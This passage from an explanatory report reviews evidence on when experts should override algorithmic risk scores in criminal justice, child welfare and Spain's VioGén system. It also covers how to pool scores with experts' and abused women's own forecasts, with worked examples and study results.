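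In a smaller Canadian study that Cohen and colleagues describe, staff lowered the risk level in 144 cases and raised it in 93, and the AUC still fell. This suggests that excessive caution doesn't explain the whole problem. The AUC also fell in an Ohio study of young offenders, but that decline was not statistically significant.

Some of these researchers had a stake in the scores. Lowenkamp helped build the PCRA, and Wormith received royalties from a tool closely related to Ontario's. That is a reason for some caution, but no study described here found that overrides improved accuracy overall.

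This is compatible with Chevalier's finding that clinicians' summary ratings add information to a total score, because she used the rating and the total together, whereas an override discards the score. An expert's opinion can contain useful information and still make the forecast worse when it replaces the score, which is one reason to consider averaging the two.

### When the score itself is wrong

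A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what experts do when a score is wrong. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child will later enter care or be the subject of another report. Some high scores are labelled "mandatory", which means staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

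For months, the tool received some incorrect data, often a zero where a family had a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Staff investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

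De-Arteaga and colleagues think this worked because staff could still open the families' records, which held the correct information. Staff had also learned the job before the tool existed, and people who learn the job with the tool may not check its scores as well.

The study measures error against the score the tool would have given without the fault. It therefore shows that staff could make up for bad data, but not whether they could do better than a tool that was working properly. Staff also investigated most of the families mistakenly labelled mandatory, and an investigation is a serious intrusion.

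### Judges who depart from the score

American judges may have to decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 such cases in one large city, where an algorithm recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. By law they could consider only whether the defendant would miss court or face a new arrest, so how accurately they predicted those outcomes is a fair test of their decisions.

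Nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if released. A judge who releases fewer people will also tend to see less misconduct, even if her forecasts are poor. To address the second problem, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest scores. The judge had detained some of those 80, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved. They relied on the court's almost random assignment of cases to judges and extrapolated from the judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

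On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by tossing a coin.

The better judges seem to have used different information. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while awaiting trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that the evidence for these explanations is only suggestive because the study had just 62 judges.

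Letting only the best judges override would be hard, because a court may not be able to identify them. About one judge in ten adds something by overriding, but these judges overrode as often as the others, and Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to show how well any particular judge performs.

Discretion can also change who bears the errors. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes research from Kentucky in which judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in releases. In Virginia, following the score would have lengthened young people's sentences, and judges prevented some of this by departing from it. Someone who thinks youth should count in an offender's favour may welcome those departures even if they made the forecasts less accurate.

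Researchers have found much the same pattern outside the courts. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments comparing the performance of people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, according to a summary by MIT Sloan, Malone's business school. For example, a doctor who reads 75% of scans correctly might reach 80% with the help of software that reads 85% correctly by itself, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the software alone. Combinations did better on tasks where people outperformed the AI. This fits the bail results, in which only the judges who could add something to the algorithm improved on it. The experiments all date from before mid-2024, so they do not include today's AI systems.

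### When staff leave the score alone

Experts can also make the opposite mistake and defer to a score they have good reason to doubt. Legal safeguards often assume that they will not. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes how the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing provided judges kept their discretion.

Experts who are free to override a score may still defer to it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 40%. Judges may also follow a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became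 much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct.

Spain's VioGén system is the usual example of experts deferring to a score. Since 2007 police officers have used it to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer completes a questionnaire, an algorithm calculates a risk level, and the level determines how much protection the woman receives. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, reports that officers left the calculated level unchanged in 95% of cases. Eticas concludes that officers had let the system decide, and cites research suggesting that they questioned it less when they were busy.

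The 95% figure is weaker evidence of deference than it sounds. It comes from a 2014 source, and according to Martinez, Garcia and colleagues, officers could raise the level but not lower it in the version used until 2024. An officer who thought a level was too high therefore could not change it. Even when officers could change the level, they may have agreed with the score because it was reasonable. To establish deference, someone would have to check, as researchers did in Allegheny, whether officers also accepted clearly wrong scores.

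Spain has since replaced that version with VioGén-2, which began operating in October 2024, and a new police protocol took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025). El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that the new model drops the lowest risk level, "no appreciable risk". El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026) reports that, a year after the change, the police commissioner responsible called the move "very positive" in technical and operational terms. This assessment concerns how well the software runs and does not show whether its forecasts improved.

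A team at Miguel Hernández University is testing how well VioGén's existing risk factors predict violence and whether to add others, according to El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026). The team's director said that the ministry had ruled out letting an algorithm decide alone. The planned additions include attempted strangulation, attacks during pregnancy and digital abuse. Borraz's *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the ministry was preparing a new protocol, which the next government would have to introduce.

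The grounds for overriding a tool should change whenever its designers change the tool. For example, an officer who hears about strangulation has a strong reason to raise the risk level if the formula leaves it out. Once the formula includes strangulation, raising the level for that reason would count it twice.

### Rules for overriding

Despite these results, Cohen and colleagues advise agencies against banning overrides. An officer who cannot change a level may supervise someone more strictly than the level requires, or adjust the answers until the tool produces the level she wants. Either would be harder to detect than an open override, and adjusting the answers would also corrupt the data.

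Written reasons are worth requiring, although they are not enough by themselves. Federal probation officers already had to give reasons and get a supervisor's approval to override a score, and accuracy still fell. But their reasons showed that they were double-counting factors the tool already included. If officers had to state on a form whether the tool already includes the factor they cite, supervisors could reject many of these override requests.

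An agency can also list the permitted grounds for an override. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests allowing overrides when the data contain errors or the case has unusual features. The Allegheny study supports the first ground, and the broken leg is an example of the second. The researchers in Minnesota would restrict which kinds of case staff may override and how far they may move the level. An agency also needs to test each listed ground against outcomes, because the sexual-offence policy was on the federal list and did more damage than officers' own discretion.

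To test overrides, an agency needs to log the original score, the new level, the reason for the change and what happened next. It can then compare overridden people with others who had the same score. But it cannot tell from the log which detentions were needless. Similarly, an AI developer that withholds a model on an expert's advice never learns what the release would have done. Courts can partly overcome this problem by comparing the many judges who handle similar cases, but a developer makes too few such decisions to do the same.

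The studies above also concern scores that predicted the outcome to some extent. They give little reason to stop experts from overriding an AI benchmark result that has no record of predicting the outcome.

Some authorities also limit how often staff may override. Cohen and colleagues report that tool developers have suggested a maximum of 10%, or even 2% to 3%, but that nobody has established the best rate. Correctional Service of Canada's *Exploring inconsistencies between actuarial measures and final decisions* (2015) cites a standard from a 2005 guide to alternatives to detention for young offenders. Under that standard, 5% to 15% of final decisions differ from the score, half of them higher and half lower.

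The override rate alone would not have revealed the problems described here, because both the federal service's 10.6% and the 5% implied by the old VioGén figure fall within the range. The requirement for balance would have worked better, since almost all the federal and Ontario overrides went upward. An imbalance does not prove that staff are wrong, because a tool may underestimate risk in a new population. In that case the agency should recalibrate the tool for everyone instead of relying on officers to correct it case by case.

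## How can a score and several experts be weighted together?

Pooling combines several estimates into one by a stated formula. It gives each estimate some weight, unlike an override, which replaces the score with an expert's opinion. Pooling requires choosing a kind of average and a weight for each source. The best weights depend on how accurate the sources are and how often they make the same mistakes.

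### Two ways to average three probabilities

Suppose Martin's hospital wants to know the chance that he will attack someone in his first month after discharge. A score gives 2%, and two psychiatrists give 10% and 20%. The plain average, or linear pool, is 10.7%.

The other common method, logarithmic pooling, averages the odds instead. The three estimates are odds of 1 to 49, 1 to 9 and 1 to 4. Multiplying them gives 1 to 1,764, and the cube root of that is about 1 to 12.1, a probability of 7.6%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, the two formulas are:

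Linear: p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Logarithmic: log-odds(p) = w₁ log-odds(p₁) + w₂ log-odds(p₂) + w₃ log-odds(p₃)

The methods differ most when someone gives a very low probability. If the score gave 0.02% instead of 2%, the plain average would fall only to 10.0%, but the log-odds average would fall to 1.7%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this sensitivity as a strength, and reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real data. But the sensitivity is a strength only if the low estimate is trustworthy, because one overconfident psychiatrist could lower the result a lot. An estimate of exactly zero would make the result zero regardless of the other estimates. A hospital that mainly fears missing a dangerous patient might therefore prefer the plain average.

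Logarithmic pooling handles new evidence better than linear pooling. Suppose the team learns that Martin has stopped taking his medication, and that this is eight times as likely if he is going to attack someone as if he is not. The team could multiply each estimate's odds by eight and then pool, or pool first and then multiply. With logarithmic pooling, both orders give 39.8%. With linear pooling, the first gives 42.6% and the second 48.9%, so the result depends on whether the team pools its estimates before or after it hears the news. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calls getting the same result in either order "external Bayesianality".

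Linear pooling has a different advantage. The pooled chance of an event does not depend on how finely people divide up the outcomes, which *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) calls the marginalization property. Suppose two psychiatrists each see a 20% chance of violence. One thinks it would probably be minor (18% minor, 2% serious) and the other thinks it would probably be serious (2% minor, 18% serious). Their plain average is still a 20% chance of violence. If the team instead pools the three outcomes (minor, serious and no violence) logarithmically, the chance of any violence drops to 13%.

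Neither formula has both properties. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) favours logarithmic pooling when the experts are known to have separate data. A hospital that refuses discharge when the combined risk estimate is above 10% would keep Martin under one formula and release him under the other, so it should choose a formula before anyone sees the estimates.

### How much weight should the score get?

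In 1969, John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for combining two forecasts. Suppose a score and a head nurse each forecast the number of assaults on Martin's ward next month. Both forecasts are unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero over time. The standard deviation, or typical spread, of the errors is 1 assault for the score and 1.5 for the nurse.

If the hospital gives the score a weight of w and the nurse the remaining 1 − w, the variance of the combined forecast (its average squared error) is:

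V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two spreads, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. As w changes, V traces a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the weight at the lowest point:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The score alone has a variance of 1 and the nurse alone has a variance of 2.25. The table shows what combining them achieves.

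| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the score | Variance with best weights | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

When the errors are uncorrelated, including the nurse's forecast cuts the variance by almost a third, even though she is much less accurate than the score. At a correlation of 0.5 she hardly helps, and an equal average is worse than the score alone. At a correlation of two thirds she gets no weight, although she is as accurate as before. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the weaker of two forecasts gets a positive weight only if the correlation is below the smaller spread divided by the larger, here 1 divided by 1.5. Above that point the formula gives the nurse a negative weight, because when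 she forecasts more assaults than the score does, both forecasts are probably too high.

A less accurate expert can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one. An outsider with a spread of 2 and errors uncorrelated with the score's would reduce the variance to 0.80, whereas the nurse, at a correlation of 0.5, reduces it only to 0.96. If the nurse relies on the same files as the score, the hospital may gain more by asking someone who knows the patients from elsewhere.

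### Why equal weights are hard to beat

These weights are best only if the hospital knows the spreads and the correlation, but in practice it has to estimate them from past forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research in which simple averages have often beaten more sophisticated weights. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle. For example, a plain average of several methods came third for yearly data in the M4 competition.

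Claeskens and colleagues explain it by treating the weight as uncertain. If errors in the weight are unrelated to the forecasts, they increase the variance of the combined forecast by the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. Equal weights avoid this increase because nobody has to estimate them.

The extra error can easily cancel out a small gain. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weights improve on the score alone by less than 0.04, and an estimated weight that is typically off by more than about 0.14 would cancel that improvement. If the errors follow a bell curve, the hospital would need about 30 months of forecasts from both the score and the nurse before it could expect to do better than the score alone. By then the nurse may have retired, or the ward may have different patients.

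As a compromise between full estimation and equal weights, the hospital can ignore the correlation and weight each source by the inverse of its variance, which gives the score a weight of 0.69. If the true correlation is 0.5, the combined estimate has a variance of 1.01, slightly worse than the score alone but much better than the 1.19 from equal weights. Claeskens and colleagues support this shortcut where weights have to be estimated, because estimating correlations as well can introduce more error.

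Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch made the best-known case for weighting a model and a person equally. Their 1990 paper, *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, compares simple statistical models, managers' forecasts and combinations of the two in five business forecasting situations. The combination beat both the model and the manager in all five. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, by 0.09 (16%) over the better of the two. As a rule of thumb, they proposed giving the model and the manager 50% each.

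The half-and-half rule should work when the model and the manager are about equally accurate and the manager knows things the database leaves out. Evidence from five business problems doesn't establish that these conditions hold in a prison or hospital. The federal probation officers in the override studies often cited factors that the tool already measured, so their errors may well have been highly correlated with the score's. In the ward example, equal weighting improves on the score alone only if the correlation between the errors is below 0.25.

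### Weighting experts by their record

An organisation that consults several experts can test each one and give more weight to those who do well. Roger Cooke, a risk analyst formerly at Delft University of Technology, developed the most widely used method of this kind, the classical model. It is a form of expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' estimates.

The analyst first writes seed questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts do not. For example, the analyst might ask how many assaults the region's secure hospitals recorded last year. For each question, the expert gives three figures that she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true value. These figures divide the possible answers into four intervals, and if she is well calibrated, the true values should fall in them 5%,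 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match those percentages at least as badly by chance. Suppose two psychiatrists, Ames and Bell, each answer ten seed questions. For Ames, 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values fall in the four intervals, so she scores about 0.83 under the standard chi-squared approximation. Bell's counts are 3, 2, 3 and 2. He is overconfident, with half of the true values outside his ranges, and scores about 0.014.

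The analyst also calculates an information score, which rises as an expert's ranges get narrower. This stops experts from earning a high weight with uselessly wide ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Ames gets about 97% of the weight and Bell gets 3%, even if Bell's information score is twice as high. The analyst can also give no weight to anyone below a minimum calibration score, choosing the minimum that makes the pooled forecast perform best. Finally, the analyst uses the weights in a linear pool of the experts' answers to the questions the organisation cares about.

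Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation* (2018) reviewed 33 applications and found that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate by this test. Credentials are not a good substitute for testing. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to elicitation for rare-disease trials, cites research in which publication records and years of experience predicted accuracy poorly.

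The weights are only as good as the seed questions. If several questions concern the same hospital, one mistaken belief about it can make several answers wrong, and the test will count them as separate errors. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction. The weights also measure only forecasting skill, so they are no guide to how much anyone's view of acceptable harm should count.

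### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 professional studies. That comparison favours performance weights, because it used the same seed questions to set and test the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises an earlier comparison, which Cooke's method won in 44 of 45 cases, for judging the results by calibration multiplied by information, the same product that sets the weights.

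Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, tested the weights on questions that had not been used to set them. For each seed question, he recalculated the weights without it and then tested them on it. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke later set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, averaging over the possible splits. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that strong would be about 0.001.

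On the questions held back for testing, performance weights scored only 75% as high as equal weights on calibration, but about twice as high on information. Their ranges were therefore narrower but less reliable, and their overall score was higher because the gain in information outweighed the loss in calibration. That may suit an engineer who needs a usable estimate, but a regulator worried about a rare disaster may prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

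Some evidence does not depend on this product. Colson and Cooke cite a study by Eggstaff and colleagues in which the true value was closer to the performance-weighted median in 74% of 75 million test predictions. Those predictions all come from repeatedly splitting the same few dozen studies, so there were far fewer than 75 million independent tests. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used data from 530 experts and 580 seed questions. The median of an equally weighted pool of the experts' full distributions was 46% better than the average of their medians, and performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the gain therefore came from pooling the experts' full distributions instead of averaging their medians.

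Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, reports that the errors in experts' best guesses seem to have very fat tails, meaning that enormous mistakes are much more common than under a bell curve. If so, a simple average may not stabilise as more experts join. An organisation that has only best guesses can reduce the effect of extreme errors by taking the median.

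Cooke has a professional stake in the method, so independent tests would be more convincing. The evidence also covers only quantities, such as a number of assaults, not the probability of a single event. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, point out that testing event probabilities reliably takes many more seed questions. An expert who gives an event a 10% chance may be right even if it happens, so the analyst needs many such forecasts to judge her accuracy. They instead weighted experts by signs of good judgement, such as how well they explained their reasoning. Most of these methods beat a simple average or median, but performed similarly to one another.

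Performance weights should help most when some members of a group are much worse than others. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested this with language models in place of human experts. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but became fragile when unreliable ones were added. Equal weights are a reasonable default when there are only a few experts of similar quality and no good seed questions.

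### Should the experts talk to each other?

Some methods keep experts apart and others, such as the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), have them discuss the case. In SHELF, experts first make their own estimates, then explain their differences and work towards a single distribution that the group can accept. Jiang and colleagues note that this requires a face-to-face meeting, which is expensive when the experts live in different countries.

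In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts discuss their estimates but do not try to reach agreement. Jiang and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts, in several sessions if necessary. Each expert studies the evidence and privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. A facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names and asks why they differ. The experts then make a second private estimate, and an analyst combines these with a formula.

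For the last step, the protocol recommends averaging the experts' low figures, best estimates and high figures separately. But if one expert expects between 0 and 10 assaults and another expects between 90 and 100, this produces a range of 45 to 55, which both think is wrong. Pooling the experts' full distributions avoids this problem because it keeps both ranges possible. Colson and Cooke (2017) compared methods on the 33 studies and found that a similar kind of averaging failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 18 of them.

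Discussion helps when people have misunderstood the question or know different facts. If one psychiatrist has counted verbal threats as violence and another has not, averaging their answers makes no sense until they have talked. But discussion can make everyone defer to the most senior person. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues list overconfidence, polarisation and groupthink among the risks in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. They also discuss the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds of anonymous feedback. The experts' answers may converge without getting more accurate, and improvement seems to depend on experts seeing each other's reasons as well as their numbers.

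A discussion can make every expert more accurate but their average less accurate. Suppose ten unbiased experts each make errors with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.2. The variance of their plain average is 0.63. After a long discussion, each expert's standard deviation falls to 1.2, but the correlation rises to 0.5 because they have adopted the same assumptions. The variance of their average rises to 0.79.

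Hanea and colleagues used the IDEA protocol in a forecasting tournament, where 150 participants, in groups of about ten, answered questions about world events. The correlations between participants' answers were effectively the same before and after discussion. This supports holding a short discussion and then collecting private estimates, but it doesn't show that people pressed to reach agreement would stay as independent.

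### When experts have already seen the score

The formulas above assume that the hospital knows what each estimate is based on. Suppose the score forecasts eight assaults next month and the nurse, working alone, would forecast four. Weighting them equally gives six. But if she sees the score first, she may move halfway towards it and forecast six herself. Averaging her new forecast with the score gives seven. The hospital has then counted the score twice, which gives it three quarters of the weight instead of half.

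The effect is easy to miss in a group. If ten nurses each move their forecast halfway towards the score and the hospital then averages the score in as an eleventh forecast, the score appears to have a weight of one in eleven, or 9%. Its true weight is about 55%, because it also makes up half of each nurse's forecast.

Double counting does little harm if the score is accurate enough to justify the extra weight. If the score's errors have a spread of 1, those of the nurse's unaided forecast have a spread of 1.5, and the two are uncorrelated, giving the score three quarters of the weight produces a variance of 0.70, close to the minimum of 0.69. If the spreads are reversed, the same weighting produces a variance of 1.33, and the hospital would do better to have the nurse forecast without the score.

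Combining probabilities can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of patients like Martin become violent, so the odds are 1 to 9. His score is four times as likely in a patient who becomes violent as in one who doesn't, which raises the odds to 4 to 9. A psychiatrist has separate evidence from an interview that doubles the odds to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. If her estimate already includes the score, 47% is the final answer, and multiplying the odds by four again would wrongly raise it to 78%.

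The opposite mistake is to average estimates that rest on independent evidence. The score alone would give Martin a 31% chance of violence, and the interview alone would give 18%. If the two are independent, the combined estimate should be 47%, higher than either, but both kinds of pooling give about 24%. An organisation with enough past cases can fit a regression to both estimates instead of guessing how much the evidence overlaps, as Chevalier did with total scores and summary ratings.

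Without such records, the simplest safeguard is to collect each expert's estimate before showing the score, then let the expert revise it and keep both versions. The first version can be pooled with the score, unlike the revised one, which already reflects it. Experts cannot always give an estimate first, because the test results may be their main evidence. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, for example, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) gave cybersecurity experts benchmark tasks and a baseline probability of 25% before asking for their estimates. Averaging those estimates with a forecast based on the same benchmark would count the benchmark twice.

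## Can the people affected predict harm?

The pooling formulas accept a probability from any source, so a hospital or police force could include a forecast from the person who would suffer the harm. This would help if those forecasts were accurate, or at least wrong in different cases than the score and the experts are. Whether affected people should have a say in the decision is a separate question, since someone may have a right to decide without being a good forecaster.

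Studies of partner violence provide the most direct test. Researchers have asked abused women how likely their partners were to attack them again, assessed the same cases with risk instruments, and later checked whether the partners did.

### Women's forecasts against four instruments

Roehl, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2005) interviewed 1,307 women in New York and Los Angeles for the largest comparison, the *Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Validation Study* (the RAVE study). Most had applied for a protection order, called the police or entered a shelter. Each woman rated from 1 to 10 how likely her partner or former partner was to physically abuse her within a year, and how likely he was to hurt her seriously. Interviewers also assessed her case with two of four instruments, chosen at random. The researchers reached 782 of the women again 6 to 12 months later, and 31% of these reported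 a new assault.

One of the instruments was the Danger Assessment, which the nursing researcher Jacquelyn Campbell first published in 1986. A woman answers 20 yes-or-no questions about known risk factors, and her total score places her in one of four danger levels. The others were DV-MOSAIC, a computer-assisted method for investigating threats, and two short instruments for probation and court officers, the Domestic Violence Screening Instrument (DVSI) and the Kingston Screening Instrument for Domestic Violence (K-SID). The table gives the AUC for each. The adjusted figures account for steps that may have prevented an assault, such as the woman moving to a shelter or the man going to jail.

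| Forecast | Any assault | Any assault, adjusted | Severe assault | Severe assault, adjusted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Danger Assessment | 0.635 | 0.674 | 0.670 | 0.687 |
| Woman's own rating | 0.599 | 0.619 | 0.610 | 0.619 |
| DV-MOSAIC | 0.513 | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.647 |
| DVSI | 0.508 | 0.595 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| K-SID | 0.516 | 0.606 | 0.514 | 0.622 |

The woman's own rating was only modestly accurate, but for any assault this single question did better than three of the four instruments.

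After the researchers adjusted for protective steps, her rating compared less well with the instruments at predicting severe assault. It was about level with the DVSI and K-SID and behind the other two. Roehl and colleagues state that every instrument did better than she did after the adjustment, though elsewhere they make an exception for the K-SID. In their table, the DVSI is 0.003 below her and the K-SID is 0.003 above her, and both gaps are too small to matter.

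The comparison put the DVSI, K-SID and DV-MOSAIC at a disadvantage. They should draw on criminal records and information about the offender, but the interviewers relied mainly on the women's answers, and the researchers had turned DV-MOSAIC into a questionnaire themselves. The women's advantage over these three instruments might therefore disappear in a court that used them properly. Campbell was also the study's principal investigator, and studies of violence risk tools by their designers have tended to report better results than independent studies.

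### The Danger Assessment relies on the woman's knowledge

The Danger Assessment gets its information from the woman. An earlier version asked whether her partner had choked her, forced her to have sex or become violently jealous, and counted her belief that he was capable of killing her as one item. So the RAVE study really compared two ways of using what the victim knows, her own judgement and a fixed scoring rule, rather than an instrument with a victim.

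The instrument's advantage over a woman's own judgement therefore probably comes partly from scoring her knowledge consistently. Dawes described the same pattern in experts. The questions may also remind her of things she would not have considered, and they draw on research into many other relationships, whereas she may know only her own.

Roehl and colleagues suggest using women's ratings of their own risk as a quick screen before a longer assessment. But if caseworkers assessed only women who rated their risk at 5 or more out of 10, they would assess 58% of women and miss 30% of those who were later assaulted. Screening out only women at the lowest level of the Danger Assessment would miss 8% of those later assaulted, but it would leave 83% of women for further assessment. A woman's rating seems more useful as an addition to a risk score than as a way to decide who needs one.

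### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

When protection prevents the predicted harm, a correct warning can be counted as a mistake, as with Martin's treatment and the police officers' grades. In 91% of the RAVE study's cases with a follow-up interview, someone took a step that could have reduced the danger. Among women at the highest level of the Danger Assessment, 41% went into hiding, compared with 7% at the lowest.

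Adjusting for these steps helps, but some of the protective factors would help to predict an assault whatever risk score they were combined with. For example, a man who can reach a woman for only two weeks has less opportunity to attack her. This may be why the K-SID's figure rose from 0.516, barely better than guessing, to 0.606 when the researchers added the protective factors to the analysis. The adjusted figures also probably overstate how well any of these methods would work in practice, because nobody at the first interview could have known how long the man would have access to the woman.

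The woman's rating and the instrument's score may also measure different risks. Her rating gained less from the adjustment than any instrument did, and Roehl and colleagues suggest that she may already have allowed for her plans. A woman who is about to enter a shelter might reasonably rate her risk at 3 out of 10, even though she thinks her partner is very dangerous. A caseworker could avoid the confusion by asking her for two ratings, one assuming she goes ahead with her plans and one assuming she takes no further precautions. The difference would also show how much protection she expects from her plans.

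The researchers also lost touch with 40% of the women, who had suffered more severe violence before the study than the others. The study's estimate of how well women forecast is too low if many of these women correctly expected another attack, and too high if many wrongly thought they were safe. Arrest records covered all 1,307 cases but contained only 18% of the new assaults that women reported, so they cannot fill the gap. When the researchers included these records, the AUC of women's ratings for any assault fell from 0.599 to 0.572, probably because the records missed many assaults.

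### Does her forecast add anything to a score?

*Battered women are good predictors of future abuse*, a University of Michigan release, gives plausible reasons why victims might forecast well or badly. Women know their abusers better than anyone else and may notice signs that are hard to measure, but trauma may dull their awareness of danger. The release describes research by Arlene Weisz, Richard Tolman and Daniel Saunders, who followed 177 women for four months. The women's predictions significantly improved on a forecast from established risk factors. Nearly all the women who predicted no severe violence were right, as were most of those who strongly predicted it.

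Cattaneo, Bell and colleagues (2007), in *Intimate Partner Violence Victims' Accuracy in Assessing Their Risk of Re-abuse*, compared 246 women's forecasts for the coming year with what they reported after 18 months. About 66% of the forecasts were right, which was better than chance, but predicting no further violence for everyone would have been right 74% of the time. Women who expected a high risk were still more likely to report new violence (about 37%) than those who expected a low one (about 21%).

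The women overestimated their risk about as often as they underestimated it. Those with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress were not wrong more often, though their mistakes tended to be overestimates. This counts against the worry that trauma makes women's predictions less accurate. Women who drank more or used more drugs were more likely to think they were safe when they were not.

*Predicting Levels of Abuse and Reassault Among Batterer Program Participants* (Heckert and Gondolf, 2004) provides the most detailed evidence on combining forecasts. Heckert and Gondolf studied men in domestic violence treatment programmes in four American cities and interviewed the men's partners every three months for 15 months. Their main aim was to identify repeat attackers, who made up 23% of the 499 cases in the main analysis.

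A formula based on the characteristics and past behaviour of the men and women identified 58% of the 113 repeat attackers. Adding the women's views of their own risk raised this to 70% (13 or 14 more men) and reduced the share of other men wrongly flagged from 19% to 16%. The gain would probably be smaller in new cases, because the researchers chose the variables partly by how well they classified these same men.

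Heckert and Gondolf also reconstructed three instruments from data they had already collected, leaving out items the data didn't cover. The instruments included the Danger Assessment and the Spousal Assault Risk Assessment (SARA), a checklist of 20 factors.

| Basis of the forecast | Repeat attackers identified | Other men wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Danger Assessment | 66% | 33% |
| Woman's forecast of violence | 52% | 26% |
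| Danger Assessment and her forecast | 63% | 27% |
| SARA | 43% | 27% |
| SARA and her forecast | 54% | 26% |

Adding the woman's forecast to the Danger Assessment reduced false alarms by six percentage points, but slightly more of the repeat attackers were missed. Adding it to SARA increased the share of repeat attackers identified by 11 percentage points, with no extra false alarms. Her forecast may have helped SARA more because SARA was weaker, or because SARA overlapped less with what she was already taking into account. The second explanation fits the formula for combining two forecasts, which gives a forecast more weight when its errors differ from the other's. The third instrument, the K-SID, identified only 11% of the repeat attackers.

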